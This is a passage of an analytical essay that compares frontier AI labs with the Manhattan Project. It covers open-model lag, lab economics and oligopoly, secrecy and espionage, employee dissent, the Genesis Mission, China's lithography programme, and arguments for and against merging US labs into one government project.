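The true delay is probably longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on public ones, and that leading labs don't always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because testers often run open models through outside hosts, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a delay of about seven months on an unusual test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture.

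Open-weight models can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the newest ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index, on which the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June. That matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's newest model had already scored 60.

The labs' income depends on whether the open models are good enough for paying customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that the recent GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. If a lab spends $2 billion on a model and a free equivalent appears after four months, the lab must earn $500 million a month above the cost of serving customers to recover its money by then. Many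 customers would stay longer, though, because switching takes work and they want the newest model.

### When more of the cost moves to inference

Labs can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. Ord uses a rule of thumb in which ten times as much inference compute is worth about five times as much pre-training compute, and a hundred times as much is worth about 25 times. If labs relied mainly on this method, their costs would look less like those of a software company, which spends heavily to develop a product and very little on each additional customer. Ord thinks this might leave more room for smaller labs.

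Suppose that the invented lab from earlier now spends $200 million a year on training instead of $1 billion, and $50 on serving each user instead of $10. A lab with 10 million users would then have a cost of $70 per user, and a lab with 200 million would have a cost of $51. The small lab's cost per user would drop from more than seven times the large lab's to about 1.4 times. Inference is also easier to spread across several sites than training, so a small lab would have less need for one enormous data centre.

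But open-weight models are less attractive when inference takes a lot of computing. Someone who downloads a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay for the computing to run it. Small labs would also need many chips to serve their customers, and larger companies have reserved much of the supply.

Labs can also use inference during training, and this could raise the fixed cost again. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The program searched through thousands of continuations to find better moves than its network could suggest unaided. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, and repeated the process with the improved network. A language-model lab could similarly use a lot of computing to find good solutions to hard problems, then train its next model on them.

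Anthropic's costs don't yet fit the version of Ord's argument that favours small labs. About two-thirds of its computing budget goes to research, training and internal use, and a lab must pay most of those costs however few customers it has.

### A lasting oligopoly or a race without a lasting lead

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, reports that the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026 and that a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. These figures support Grogan's view that expensive pre-training gives no lasting advantage.

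However, only nine of the 17 changes in Epoch AI's data moved the lead to a different company, and that company was always OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In the other eight, a lab overtook its own earlier model. Some changes are also too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points in December 2025, but the range of uncertainty around each score is about ten points wide.

The set of leading labs has changed far less than their ranking. In September 2024 the five highest-rated labs in Korinek and Vipra's table were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Epoch AI estimated the computing power of the same five at the end of 2025. It also reports that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers can still offer cheap alternatives.

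The evidence therefore fits an oligopoly whose members have to keep spending to stay in it. In another of Zhang and Zhang's simulations, a leading firm stops investing and its market share falls from 25% to almost nothing within three years. The three-year figure is unreliable, partly because they give one of the parameters behind it as 2.8 in one place and 1.5 in another. But the decline itself is plausible, since customers have less reason to pay for a model once a rival offers a better one.

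Such an oligopoly need not be very profitable. Anthropic, for example, was still making an operating loss in the first half of 2026. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, because efficient firms may simply have won more customers. A better sign of market power would be prices that stayed well above costs, including research, even though customers had other models to choose from.

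Two developments could turn the race into a lasting lead for one lab. Investors could stop funding the labs that are behind, leaving only those with enough revenue to fund themselves. Or a lab's internal models could speed up its research so much that rivals fall further behind with each generation, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. Epoch AI's index might not show such a lead at first, because a lab can use its best model for research for months before letting anyone else test it.

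## Ownership, secrecy and purpose in the two enterprises

The US government owned the Manhattan Project's land, patents and bombs, and hid the purpose of the work from most of the people doing it. Frontier labs belong to founders and investors, sell to the public and lose staff to one another. The two enterprises are most alike in using a feared rival as the reason to hurry. People now compare two state programmes with the Manhattan Project, and China's effort to build advanced chip-making machines resembles it far more than the American Genesis Mission does.

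### Who sets the goal and who owns the result

The army relied on private contractors but gave them no claim on the bomb. Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, wanted the government to hold the patents on everything the project invented, and Groves and Roosevelt supported him. According to Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, the project's patent staff had recorded more than 5,600 inventions and secretly filed about 2,100 patent applications by January 1947. The Manhattan District's official history records that the president put all these patent rights in Bush's custody.

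Patents normally make inventions public, so the government had to use a law from the First World War to keep the programme's applications secret. It sought patents partly to stop scientists and contractors from using their own to influence atomic policy. Szilard, who had invented the first nuclear reactors with Enrico Fermi, had tried to use his rights to gain more say in how the army ran the project. Groves told him to sign them over or leave, and he signed. Glenn Seaborg and the other chemists who first separated plutonium had a stronger position, because they had done most of the basic work before they had a government contract. Their dispute lasted about a decade, until the Atomic Energy Commission awarded them $100,000 each.

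At a frontier lab, the company owns the models, and its executives decide what to build and when to release it. Even the board may be unable to overrule them. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in the autumn of 2023, but he fought the decision and soon got his job back. Peggy Noonan recalls the episode in *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, a Mint column that first ran in the Wall Street Journal in October 2026. The directors had less power over Altman than Groves had on the Manhattan Project, where he could make an inventor give up his rights.

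Poneman (2024) argues in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that governments have missed their chance to monopolise AI, because the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment are private. The US government is a customer of the labs, though one with unusual powers. In early 2026 a software developer asked Katherine Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would require it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI. She said no, adding "We control which models we deploy", according to the discussion site SoylentNews. Around the same time, the Defense Department threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require businesses to accept government contracts.

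The labs disagree about how far to defer to the state. According to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), Altman wrote that he was terrified of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government. Semafor describes Anthropic as seeing a moral duty to check the government when the two conflict. Manhattan Project contractors did not face this choice over the bomb because they never owned one.

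### Secrecy, spies and models that anyone can download

Groves first wanted Los Alamos to be a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform. Many of the scientists Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected, so Groves backed down and relied on fences, badges and compartmentalization (telling people only what they needed to know for their own jobs). Oppenheimer thought scientists had to talk to one another to solve problems. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, the two men compromised on a weekly colloquium that scientists could attend and technicians could not. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules, although Los Alamos needed them. Night patrols picked up about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock up.

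Outside the project's sites, the government relied on cooperation to keep the secret. In June 1943 Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, asked editors not to mention atomic energy at all. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, a reporter from *The Cleveland Press* still came across Los Alamos and published an account naming Oppenheimer as its director. Every worker signed a pledge of silence, according to the Nuclear Museum, but security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks. Most were careless talk, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Several involved clergymen in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

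These measures worked against Germany and Japan, whose spies learned only rumours, but failed against the Soviet Union. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) describes three spies who were at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing about one another: the British physicist Klaus Fuchs, the young American physicist Theodore Hall and the army machinist David Greenglass. Most of the Soviet sources volunteered, more out of political conviction than for money. Compartments could not stop Fuchs, because his work on the theory of the bomb gave him a legitimate reason to know its design. The spies probably brought the first Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, notes that army officials writing an internal history in 1944 believed they had kept any substantial information from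 getting out.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American physicists had almost stopped publishing on fission, inferred that the work had become secret, and wrote to warn Stalin. Frontier AI labs have also cut back on publishing, but people already know what they are working on.

A lab that wanted wartime secrecy would have to stop its staff from leaving, but California law lets them go straight to a competitor. Researchers still publish some papers, and the developers of open-weight models give away the finished models. The leading American labs, however, keep the parameters of their best models secret.

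Stealing a frontier model's parameters could do more immediate damage than Fuchs did. He gave the Soviet Union a design, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and make plutonium, and they tested their first bomb four years after the Americans. A thief who copied a frontier model would have the finished product and, with enough chips, could run it immediately. But the copy would lose its value quickly, since the leading model typically stays in first place for only about seven weeks.

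Tighter secrecy would cause problems of its own. Hatz cites the researchers Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's ability to deliberate and the trust that rivals need to cooperate. If labs hid their work as thoroughly as Los Alamos did, outsiders would also find it harder to learn about dangerous behaviour in a model.

### One weapon or a technology for everything

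The Manhattan Project had a definite end point, a working bomb. A frontier lab has no equivalent, because it sells each model and then starts on a better one. Even a lab that announced it had reached AGI would have to stay ahead of its competitors.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even one crude bomb changes how other countries treat it, whereas the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. It adds that companies want to spread their models widely because that is how they make money. The army wanted to keep the bomb and the knowledge behind it from spreading.

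Electricity may be a better precedent. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, points out that no government ever ran a Manhattan Project for electricity, even though tanks, missiles and the factories that make them depend on it. Martin and Halina also prefer this comparison. Private companies built the electrical grid piecemeal, people disagreed about its form and who should control it, and governments had to regulate it before it could work on a large scale.

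The comparison with electricity fits AI as a business but may not fit what some labs are trying to do. If one lab's models sped up its research so much that rivals could never catch up, that lab would have something close to the all-or-nothing advantage of the bomb. So far labs have kept overtaking one another, which fits the electricity comparison better. But Anthropic's recent acceleration, most of which METR attributed to the use of AI, is a reason not to treat the question as settled.

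### The rival that justified the hurry

The Manhattan Project began because of a mistaken fear of a German bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The US Army created the Manhattan District two months after Hitler's decision.

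The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that reason, but the project's factories were already running, and Klare (2025) writes in *The Nation* that the leaders of Los Alamos chose to speed up the work. Their purpose was now to end the war with Japan. Historians still debate whether the bomb was needed for that. Noonan argues that it was meant to avoid an invasion that could have caused millions of casualties, while Klare describes Japan as already close to surrender.

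American officials name China most often as the country's rival in AI. At least one use of the Manhattan Project comparison predates this rivalry. In 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk proposing a Manhattan Project for AI with about 50 of the best people in the field, according to 凤凰网's *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼* (2026). Two years later he reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. The officials found no evidence of such a project, and one later called the claim a sales pitch, according to a *New Yorker* investigation summarised in Kanchwala's *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026).

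China is a far more serious competitor in AI than Germany was in the race for the atomic bomb. Its models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, and many of them are open-weight, so American researchers can download and test them. Groves had no comparable way to examine the German programme. Outsiders still can't see the models that Chinese companies have not released, or tell how much the Chinese state wants AGI.

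The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objects that talk of an arms race makes any limit on those companies look unpatriotic. Lobbyists can use the rivalry with China that way even if the threat is real. But without that threat, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete with each other for customers, staff and investors. The American rush to build frontier AI therefore depends less on a foreign rival than the bomb did in 1942, and news that China had given up might do even less to stop it than Germany's surrender did to stop work at Los Alamos.

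### Dissent then and now

Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb, and he left in late 1944 when he learned that Germany had abandoned the effort. Others stayed and tried to influence how the government would use the weapon. The Franck Report of June 1945 opposed attacking a Japanese city without first demonstrating the bomb, as Spicker notes in an essay on AI and warfare. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard asking President Harry Truman to make the decision himself, and to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender.

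Secrecy weakened all three protests. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, wartime rules suppressed the scientists' dissent while fear of Germany justified their continued work. Since the public did not know about the bomb, the scientists could appeal only to the officials whose plans they opposed. They also appealed only when the bomb was almost ready.

More than 1,100 employees of AI labs had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" when it launched in July 2026. That is about 16 times as many as signed Szilard's petition, though the labs' staff knew what they were building and most of the Manhattan Project's workers didn't. The employees could also address the public directly. The Franck Report and the petition dealt with the use of a weapon that was nearly finished, while the employees' letter was about how fast companies should develop AI, so there is still time for it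 to have an effect.

The employees have a financial reason to hesitate that the wartime scientists lacked, since a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares. But a lab needs its researchers, and a competitor would hire them if they left, so threatening to resign gives them some leverage. Resigning in protest can also backfire. Rotblat's departure took one physicist out of weapons work, but a group of employees who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which became another competitor.

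By the autumn, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for controls on the pace of development. When *Vanity Fair*'s editor asked Altman whether he would press a button that paused every lab at once, he replied that the companies would first need "things like antitrust exemptions". Competition law does limit what rivals may agree among themselves, and an agreement to slow down could look like a cartel, though Noonan dismisses Altman's answer as the evasion of a billionaire with lawyers. No executive today can halt more than one lab, whereas in 1945 the president could have ordered the whole Manhattan Project to stop.

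### How well the critics' arguments hold up

Noonan mainly argues that the government began and ran the Manhattan Project, whereas private companies started AI and nobody who represents the public oversees it. The contrast is broadly right, but she simplifies the wartime case. Physicists had to persuade Roosevelt that a bomb was possible, and most of Congress knew nothing about the project. She also overstates the agreement about AI's dangers when she writes that all of its inventors and leaders admit it could cause physical disaster. Yann LeCun, for example, has long dismissed such fears. Her best point is that the wartime scientists took their risks during a war that was killing millions, and the labs have no comparable excuse.

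Oppenheimer's team also had a way to check its worst fear, that the first test could ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer overrode the few physicists who worried about this only after consulting colleagues and reviewing their calculations. AI researchers have no accepted equations for a comparable calculation about a system more capable than its makers. Noonan says that opponents of regulation still cite the episode as proof that every new technology attracts exotic fears.

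Martin and Halina argue in a 2019 article that a crash programme is much riskier when scientists don't understand the principles behind what they are building. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* takes nearly the opposite view, describing the current race as resting on known mathematics and model designs. Both are partly right. Labs can predict roughly how much a model's text prediction will improve with more compute, which is enough to justify a large investment. But they have no theory that predicts what the model will be able to do or whether it will behave as they intend.

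Two other differences that Martin and Halina identified between the bomb project and AI have weakened. They pointed out that the bomb project benefited from scientists fleeing Europe in the 1930s. American AI labs also depend on researchers from abroad, although these researchers work for competing companies. In 2019 Martin and Halina also wrote that concerns about AI did not match the fear of Nazi Germany. Lab leaders now speak of existential risk, but much of their fear is about the technology they are building, whereas the Manhattan Project's scientists mainly feared a bomb built by someone else, at least until 1945.

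The economic historian Adam Tooze, writing in the *Financial Times* in October 2026, objects to the comparison because it makes AI seem urgent and tragic but also reassures people. Los Alamos brings to mind serious scientists working for a just cause. He argues that the main figures in AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned about existential risks and asked for regulation, people immediately suspected them of trying to protect a fragile monopoly. He finds it hard to imagine the missile makers of the Cold War clashing with Wall Street over nuclear safety.

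Tooze also argues that risks on the scale now discussed entered the nuclear arms race only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, but some physicists had considered such risks earlier, when they worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His own evidence also makes the nuclear past look more like the present. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. Much of it went to private contractors, who worked to keep officials in Washington alarmed so that the money would continue. The later arms industry may therefore be a better guide to the labs' incentives than the wartime project.

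In *War on the Rocks*, Gibbons likens the heads of AI labs to a president with sole power to order a nuclear attack. She notes that the president's order would cause deaths directly and within the hour, whereas an executive who releases a model causes harm only if other people later misuse it, perhaps on a large scale. She argues that the government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. Calls for a new Manhattan Project work against this, because the politicians who make them usually want to go faster.

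Hatz gives the best defence of studying the nuclear case. In the works she reviews, scholars draw on it for concepts that describe a race, for warnings about policies that failed, and for precedents that make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful too. But this defence applies only to careful historical work and doesn't justify using the Manhattan Project as a slogan. Martin and Halina warn that people who invoke the project are borrowing its reputation for success, and a politician can do that without learning anything from the history.

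### What the defenders want to keep

The CSIS article is by Major General Jake Kwon, an Army strategist, and Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at the think tank. They concede that AI needs a network of companies more than secluded laboratories, but they want to revive the Army's supporting role. Reservists and National Guard units could help build data centres and power supplies, and counterintelligence and cybersecurity teams could help companies protect them.

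Their argument fits the Manhattan Project's spending, most of which went to factories. But technology companies can already raise hundreds of billions of dollars and hire builders, so they don't have the problem the Army solved in 1942. Help with security is more useful to them, because a company will struggle to keep out a foreign intelligence service on its own. Even with that help, spies may get through, as Fuchs got past Army counterintelligence in the 1940s.

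In *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, Malmgren (2026) expects the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to apply AI to science, to start a scientific revolution. In her account, Trump and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, want to take control of science away from a bureaucracy that defends its orthodoxies. She gives examples of people who challenged orthodox views and turned out to be right, such as the doctors who showed that bacteria cause ulcers.

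The Manhattan Project is an odd model for Malmgren's prediction that AI will overturn scientific dogmas. The prediction may be right, but the project isn't evidence for it. The project applied physics that most specialists already accepted, on an industrial scale and under military command. Tooze adds that it began an era of government-funded research at large universities, a system that Trump's administration and Musk strongly oppose.

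### The Genesis Mission

Trump's administration wants Genesis to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. It plans to connect supercomputers, AI models, scientific instruments and decades of public data in one platform, according to El Español's *Innovar en lo inimaginable o morir* (2026). An AI system could read the literature, propose an experiment, send it to a robotic laboratory and use the result to choose the next one. The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories for this, with about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technicians and around $20 billion of funding a year. That budget covers all the laboratories' work, not just Genesis, and is less than 3% of what the four largest technology companies expect to spend on capital projects in 2026.

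The government owns the laboratories and the data, but private companies have much of the most advanced AI. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including AI, chip and cloud companies. Zhang Zhipeng argues in the South China Morning Post that this reverses the wartime arrangement and has turned the American state from an owner into a tenant. The comparison is a little unfair, because the companies also gain access to facilities they could not easily build. But the government could lose access to a model it rents, and would have a much weaker claim on it than it had on the patents Groves made Szilard sign over.

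Genesis is also much more open than the Manhattan Project was. Trump launched it with a published order, and the department advertises its goals. Some of the work will still be secret, because the first challenges the department published point to nuclear weapons (Scoles, 2026, *Genesis is sold as AI for science*). The programme may therefore help to design or maintain the weapons that the Manhattan Project invented.

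Genesis has no single end point. Dans (2026) writes in *Genesis* that the Manhattan Project produced one technology, while Genesis is supposed to produce a machine for making discoveries. The administration plans to start with at least 20 challenges, in fields that range from nuclear fusion to biotechnology. Some of these could have clear tests of success, but there is no agreed way to measure whether Genesis has met its overall target of making science twice as productive.

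In the order, Trump describes a race for global technological dominance, and Dans reads Genesis mainly as an answer to China's rise as a scientific power. Chinese researchers published 273,900 papers on AI in 2024, up from 60,100 in 2015. This is better evidence of a competitor than Roosevelt had, but it shows only general scientific strength, not that China is close to any particular breakthrough.

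### China's chip-making machines

In December 2025, Reuters reported that engineers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which only ASML makes. People familiar with the work called it China's version of the Manhattan Project. The prototype could generate extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

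This effort shares more with the Manhattan Project than Genesis or the frontier labs do. The state sets the goal, and the technology company Huawei coordinates the companies and research institutes working towards it. The team includes former ASML engineers, and Reuters reported that at least one recruit had received an identity card with a false name, much as leading scientists travelled under code names during the war. Success will also be easy to recognise by whether the machine prints usable chips. But the effort's purpose is broader than the bomb's, because the chips could go into phones and data centres as well as weapons.

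The motives also differ. The Manhattan Project was a response to a guess that Germany was secretly building a bomb, whereas China is responding to export controls that openly keep ASML's best machines out of its factories. China's engineers also know that the machine can work, because ASML has sold such machines for years. In this they resemble the Soviet physicists after 1945, who were trying to reproduce a device that another country had already built, with help from people who had worked on the original.

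## Whether to merge the labs into one government project

Merging the leading American labs would give one project roughly three to six times the computing power of the largest lab. Supporters hope a merger would keep China from getting the technology and put it under public control. Critics reply that a single project would concentrate power in the United States and could push China into a race or even a war. Neither side has much direct evidence, since nobody has built superintelligence or merged the labs trying to build it.

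### The argument for a government project

Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for a government project in "The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks it would soon make the entire American arsenal obsolete, so that a lead of a few months could decide a war. He argues that a start-up can't protect such a technology from Chinese spies and that a start-up's chief executive should not command it. He also fears that competing labs would rush ahead when they ought to pause, and that regulators couldn't keep up with a situation that changed every week. He concludes that the government will end up in charge and should prepare early.

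The project Aschenbrenner predicts could be a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the government rather than a full nationalisation. The companies might work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, to give Congress more say than it had over the Manhattan Project. Companies could later sell civilian versions of the technology, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

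Aschenbrenner supports these predictions mostly with analogies. In early 2020, American officials went from playing down Covid-19 to shutting the country within weeks, and Congress spent more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months before the full effort began. Both cases show that the US government can act suddenly and on a huge scale, but not that it would merge competing companies. To get Covid vaccines, it placed large orders with several rival manufacturers. By late 2026 it had not merged any AI labs, though his predictions run until 2028.

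The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission also starts from the rivalry with China. It calls for a race to AGI because it assumes that arriving second would be very damaging. But it asked Congress for multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and for priority access to supplies, which would leave the labs separate.

The premises behind these proposals have very different degrees of support.

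| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence could arrive within years | Extrapolation from recent progress; experts disagree widely |
| The first country to have it gains a decisive military advantage | Mostly asserted, by analogy with nuclear weapons |
| China can steal models from private labs | Known thefts from technology companies; reports of stolen models come from unnamed people |
| China is racing to superintelligence | Large investments in AI, but their purpose is disputed |
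| A government project would be safer and more secure | Mostly asserted; Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project |

### What the security case rests on

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the most detailed security argument. The brothers, who run Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including lab staff, intelligence professionals and former special forces soldiers. They conclude that all the frontier labs "are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside them.

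Some of their evidence is public. A former Google engineer took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and hackers backed by the Chinese state obtained a Microsoft key that gave them access to sensitive customer data. These cases show that China targets American technology companies and sometimes succeeds, but not that it has copied a frontier model. For evidence of copying, Harris and Harris rely on unnamed insiders, who said foreign states were regularly stealing the parameters of leading models. They also report an estimate that a cheap attack could close a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. They understandably withhold the method, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

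A national project could not be kept secret as Los Alamos was. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much energy to conceal. China would know about it from the start, speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort. Harris and Harris therefore want the project to include offensive operations that delay Chinese progress. They accept that this could lead to escalation, but argue that a private lab close to superintelligence would provoke sabotage too.

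The brothers are less enthusiastic about government management than the title of their report suggests. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists they interviewed doubted that officials could run such a fast-moving project from day to day. The brothers propose a partnership in which the Energy Department supervises and companies do most of the technical work. Private investors would keep paying for more capable models in return for a share of the profits, and the government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI.

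The government would struggle to pay for everything. In early 2025 the brothers expected the large cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure that year, which they put at almost 20% of federal discretionary spending. Four companies expect to spend roughly $730 billion in 2026, which would be nearly half of the same budget.

The security evidence is a stronger case for protecting the labs better than for merging them. Harris and Harris themselves want many of their measures to go ahead without a national project. The government could help several companies vet staff, build secure data centres and catch spies. One site might be cheaper to protect than five, but an attack on it would do more damage.

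### How much computing power a merger would add

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run a national project could complete by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool private chips and spend $244 billion a year, which by their figures is the same share of GDP as NASA's spending at its peak. They did not predict or recommend such a project.

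Their calculation spreads the spending over three years and sets aside 20% for costs other than hardware. At the start, a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so about $45,000 buys 10¹⁵. They assume that a dollar buys 30% more each year. Three years of spending therefore buy as much as 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 years at the starting price:

0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.7 × 10²² operations a second

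A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds. Berg and Ho assume that the chips reach 40% of their peak speed and work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives

1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

Extrapolating Nvidia's sales gives a similar answer. The United States had about $99 billion of AI hardware in mid-2025, and if past trends continued, its companies would buy about another $230 billion each year. The country would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho calculate that these chips could do 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. That looks a little high, because an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At 40% of peak speed, the total would be 1.9 × 10²⁹, which is closer to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4.

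They estimate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand, and think the government could get this much by taking priority over other users of the gas plants already due to open in 2027. But they list 40% utilisation among the assumptions behind the power figure. If they scaled the power down to match, the figure is too low, because a chip running well below its peak speed can still draw most of its rated power.

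A government project isn't needed to raise the money. Four private companies already expect to spend roughly $730 billion on capital projects in 2026, though not all of it goes to AI. A merger would, however, pool compute, which Berg and Ho estimated would give the largest project four or five times as much, even without new spending.

Epoch AI's later counts give a similar range. The five leading American labs used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents in December 2025, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. If the government also took the other AI chips belonging to the five largest American owners, the project would have about six times as many as OpenAI. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so merging the labs alone would bring forward the next increase in scale by about 11 months, and taking the other chips too would bring it forward by about 16 months.

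A private lab could conceivably reach the size of this national project. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Another 17-fold increase would give it nearly 30 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, more than the 27 million estimated for the national project. But 30 million is about twice what the whole world had at the start of 2026, so a shortage of chips may well prevent such growth. OpenAI also needs much of its computing power to serve customers.

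A merged project would have the same conflict between training models and serving customers. To put every chip into one run, it would have to close most of the labs' commercial services for 100 days. It would also have to learn how to train at a new scale, because the proposed run is 400 times as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Berg and Ho note that labs need trial runs between such steps, and more money can't always speed up those runs. A war over Taiwan could persuade the US government to start a national project, but it would also cut off the supply of the most advanced chips.

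### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote it for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They call it a rough research note and tentatively conclude that centralising would do more harm than good.

A merger would reduce racing among Western labs by removing domestic competitors. But Hadshar and Davidson expect a smaller benefit than this suggests, because teams inside the project could still race one another, and regulation could slow several labs without merging them. Competition also helps safety in some ways, by giving labs reasons to examine their rivals' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

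Merging the labs could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooled computing power might give the United States a longer lead, which would make it easier to slow down later. A country that is a year ahead can stop for six months of safety work and stay in front. But China might respond by merging its own labs, and might do so faster. A large project could also suffer from bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas. And a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, however long its lead.

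The effect on security is also uncertain. Suppose that each of three labs has an independent 10% chance of having its best model stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A single project with the same defences would face only a 10% risk, and it could probably afford better defences. But it would also be a more valuable target, and if spies tried hard enough to raise its risk above 27%, the merger would have made theft more likely. Hadshar and Davidson think centralising would do more to stop weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, than to stop China, which has the skill and would have an even stronger motive.

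Critics of a merger worry most about concentration of power. They argue that a single project would have no rivals with the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best models widely, so everyone else would have weaker AI. The White House could also work more closely with one project than with five. All this would make it easier for a few insiders to seize power.

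Good design could limit these dangers. The project could be restricted to training and testing the basic models, then giving many companies versions close to the best to adapt and sell. The law could forbid the project to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media. Harris and Harris want several people to approve major decisions, overseers to talk directly to researchers, and whistleblowers to have legal protection. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that companies share their technology today because they need customers, while a single project would do so only because a policy required it. Officials could reverse that policy, and the project might become powerful enough to ignore them.

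Their conclusion depends on how they weigh the risks. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which is lower than many people who study the subject would put it. Someone who put it at 50% might accept more concentrated power in return for even a modest reduction in racing. They also acknowledge that they may be wrong about security, which only a central project might be able to achieve, or about regulation, because governments might be unable to restrain several labs. They think the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects, and that one well-governed project could be better than several badly regulated ones.

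### Whether a merger is bound to happen

Aschenbrenner describes a government project as inevitable, and some people argue that if it is, planning should start now. Hadshar and Davidson accept that early planning would help if a merger were certain, but they don't think it is, and they answer three arguments for inevitability.

Economies of scale reduce the number of labs that can survive, but not necessarily to one. Hadshar and Davidson argue that there is room for a second project if revenue is more than double the cost of training. This condition is slightly too simple, because competition also lowers prices. In the earlier example of market entry, a second firm can survive only if a monopolist would earn at least 2.25 times the fixed cost. Competition law is also an obstacle to a monopoly.

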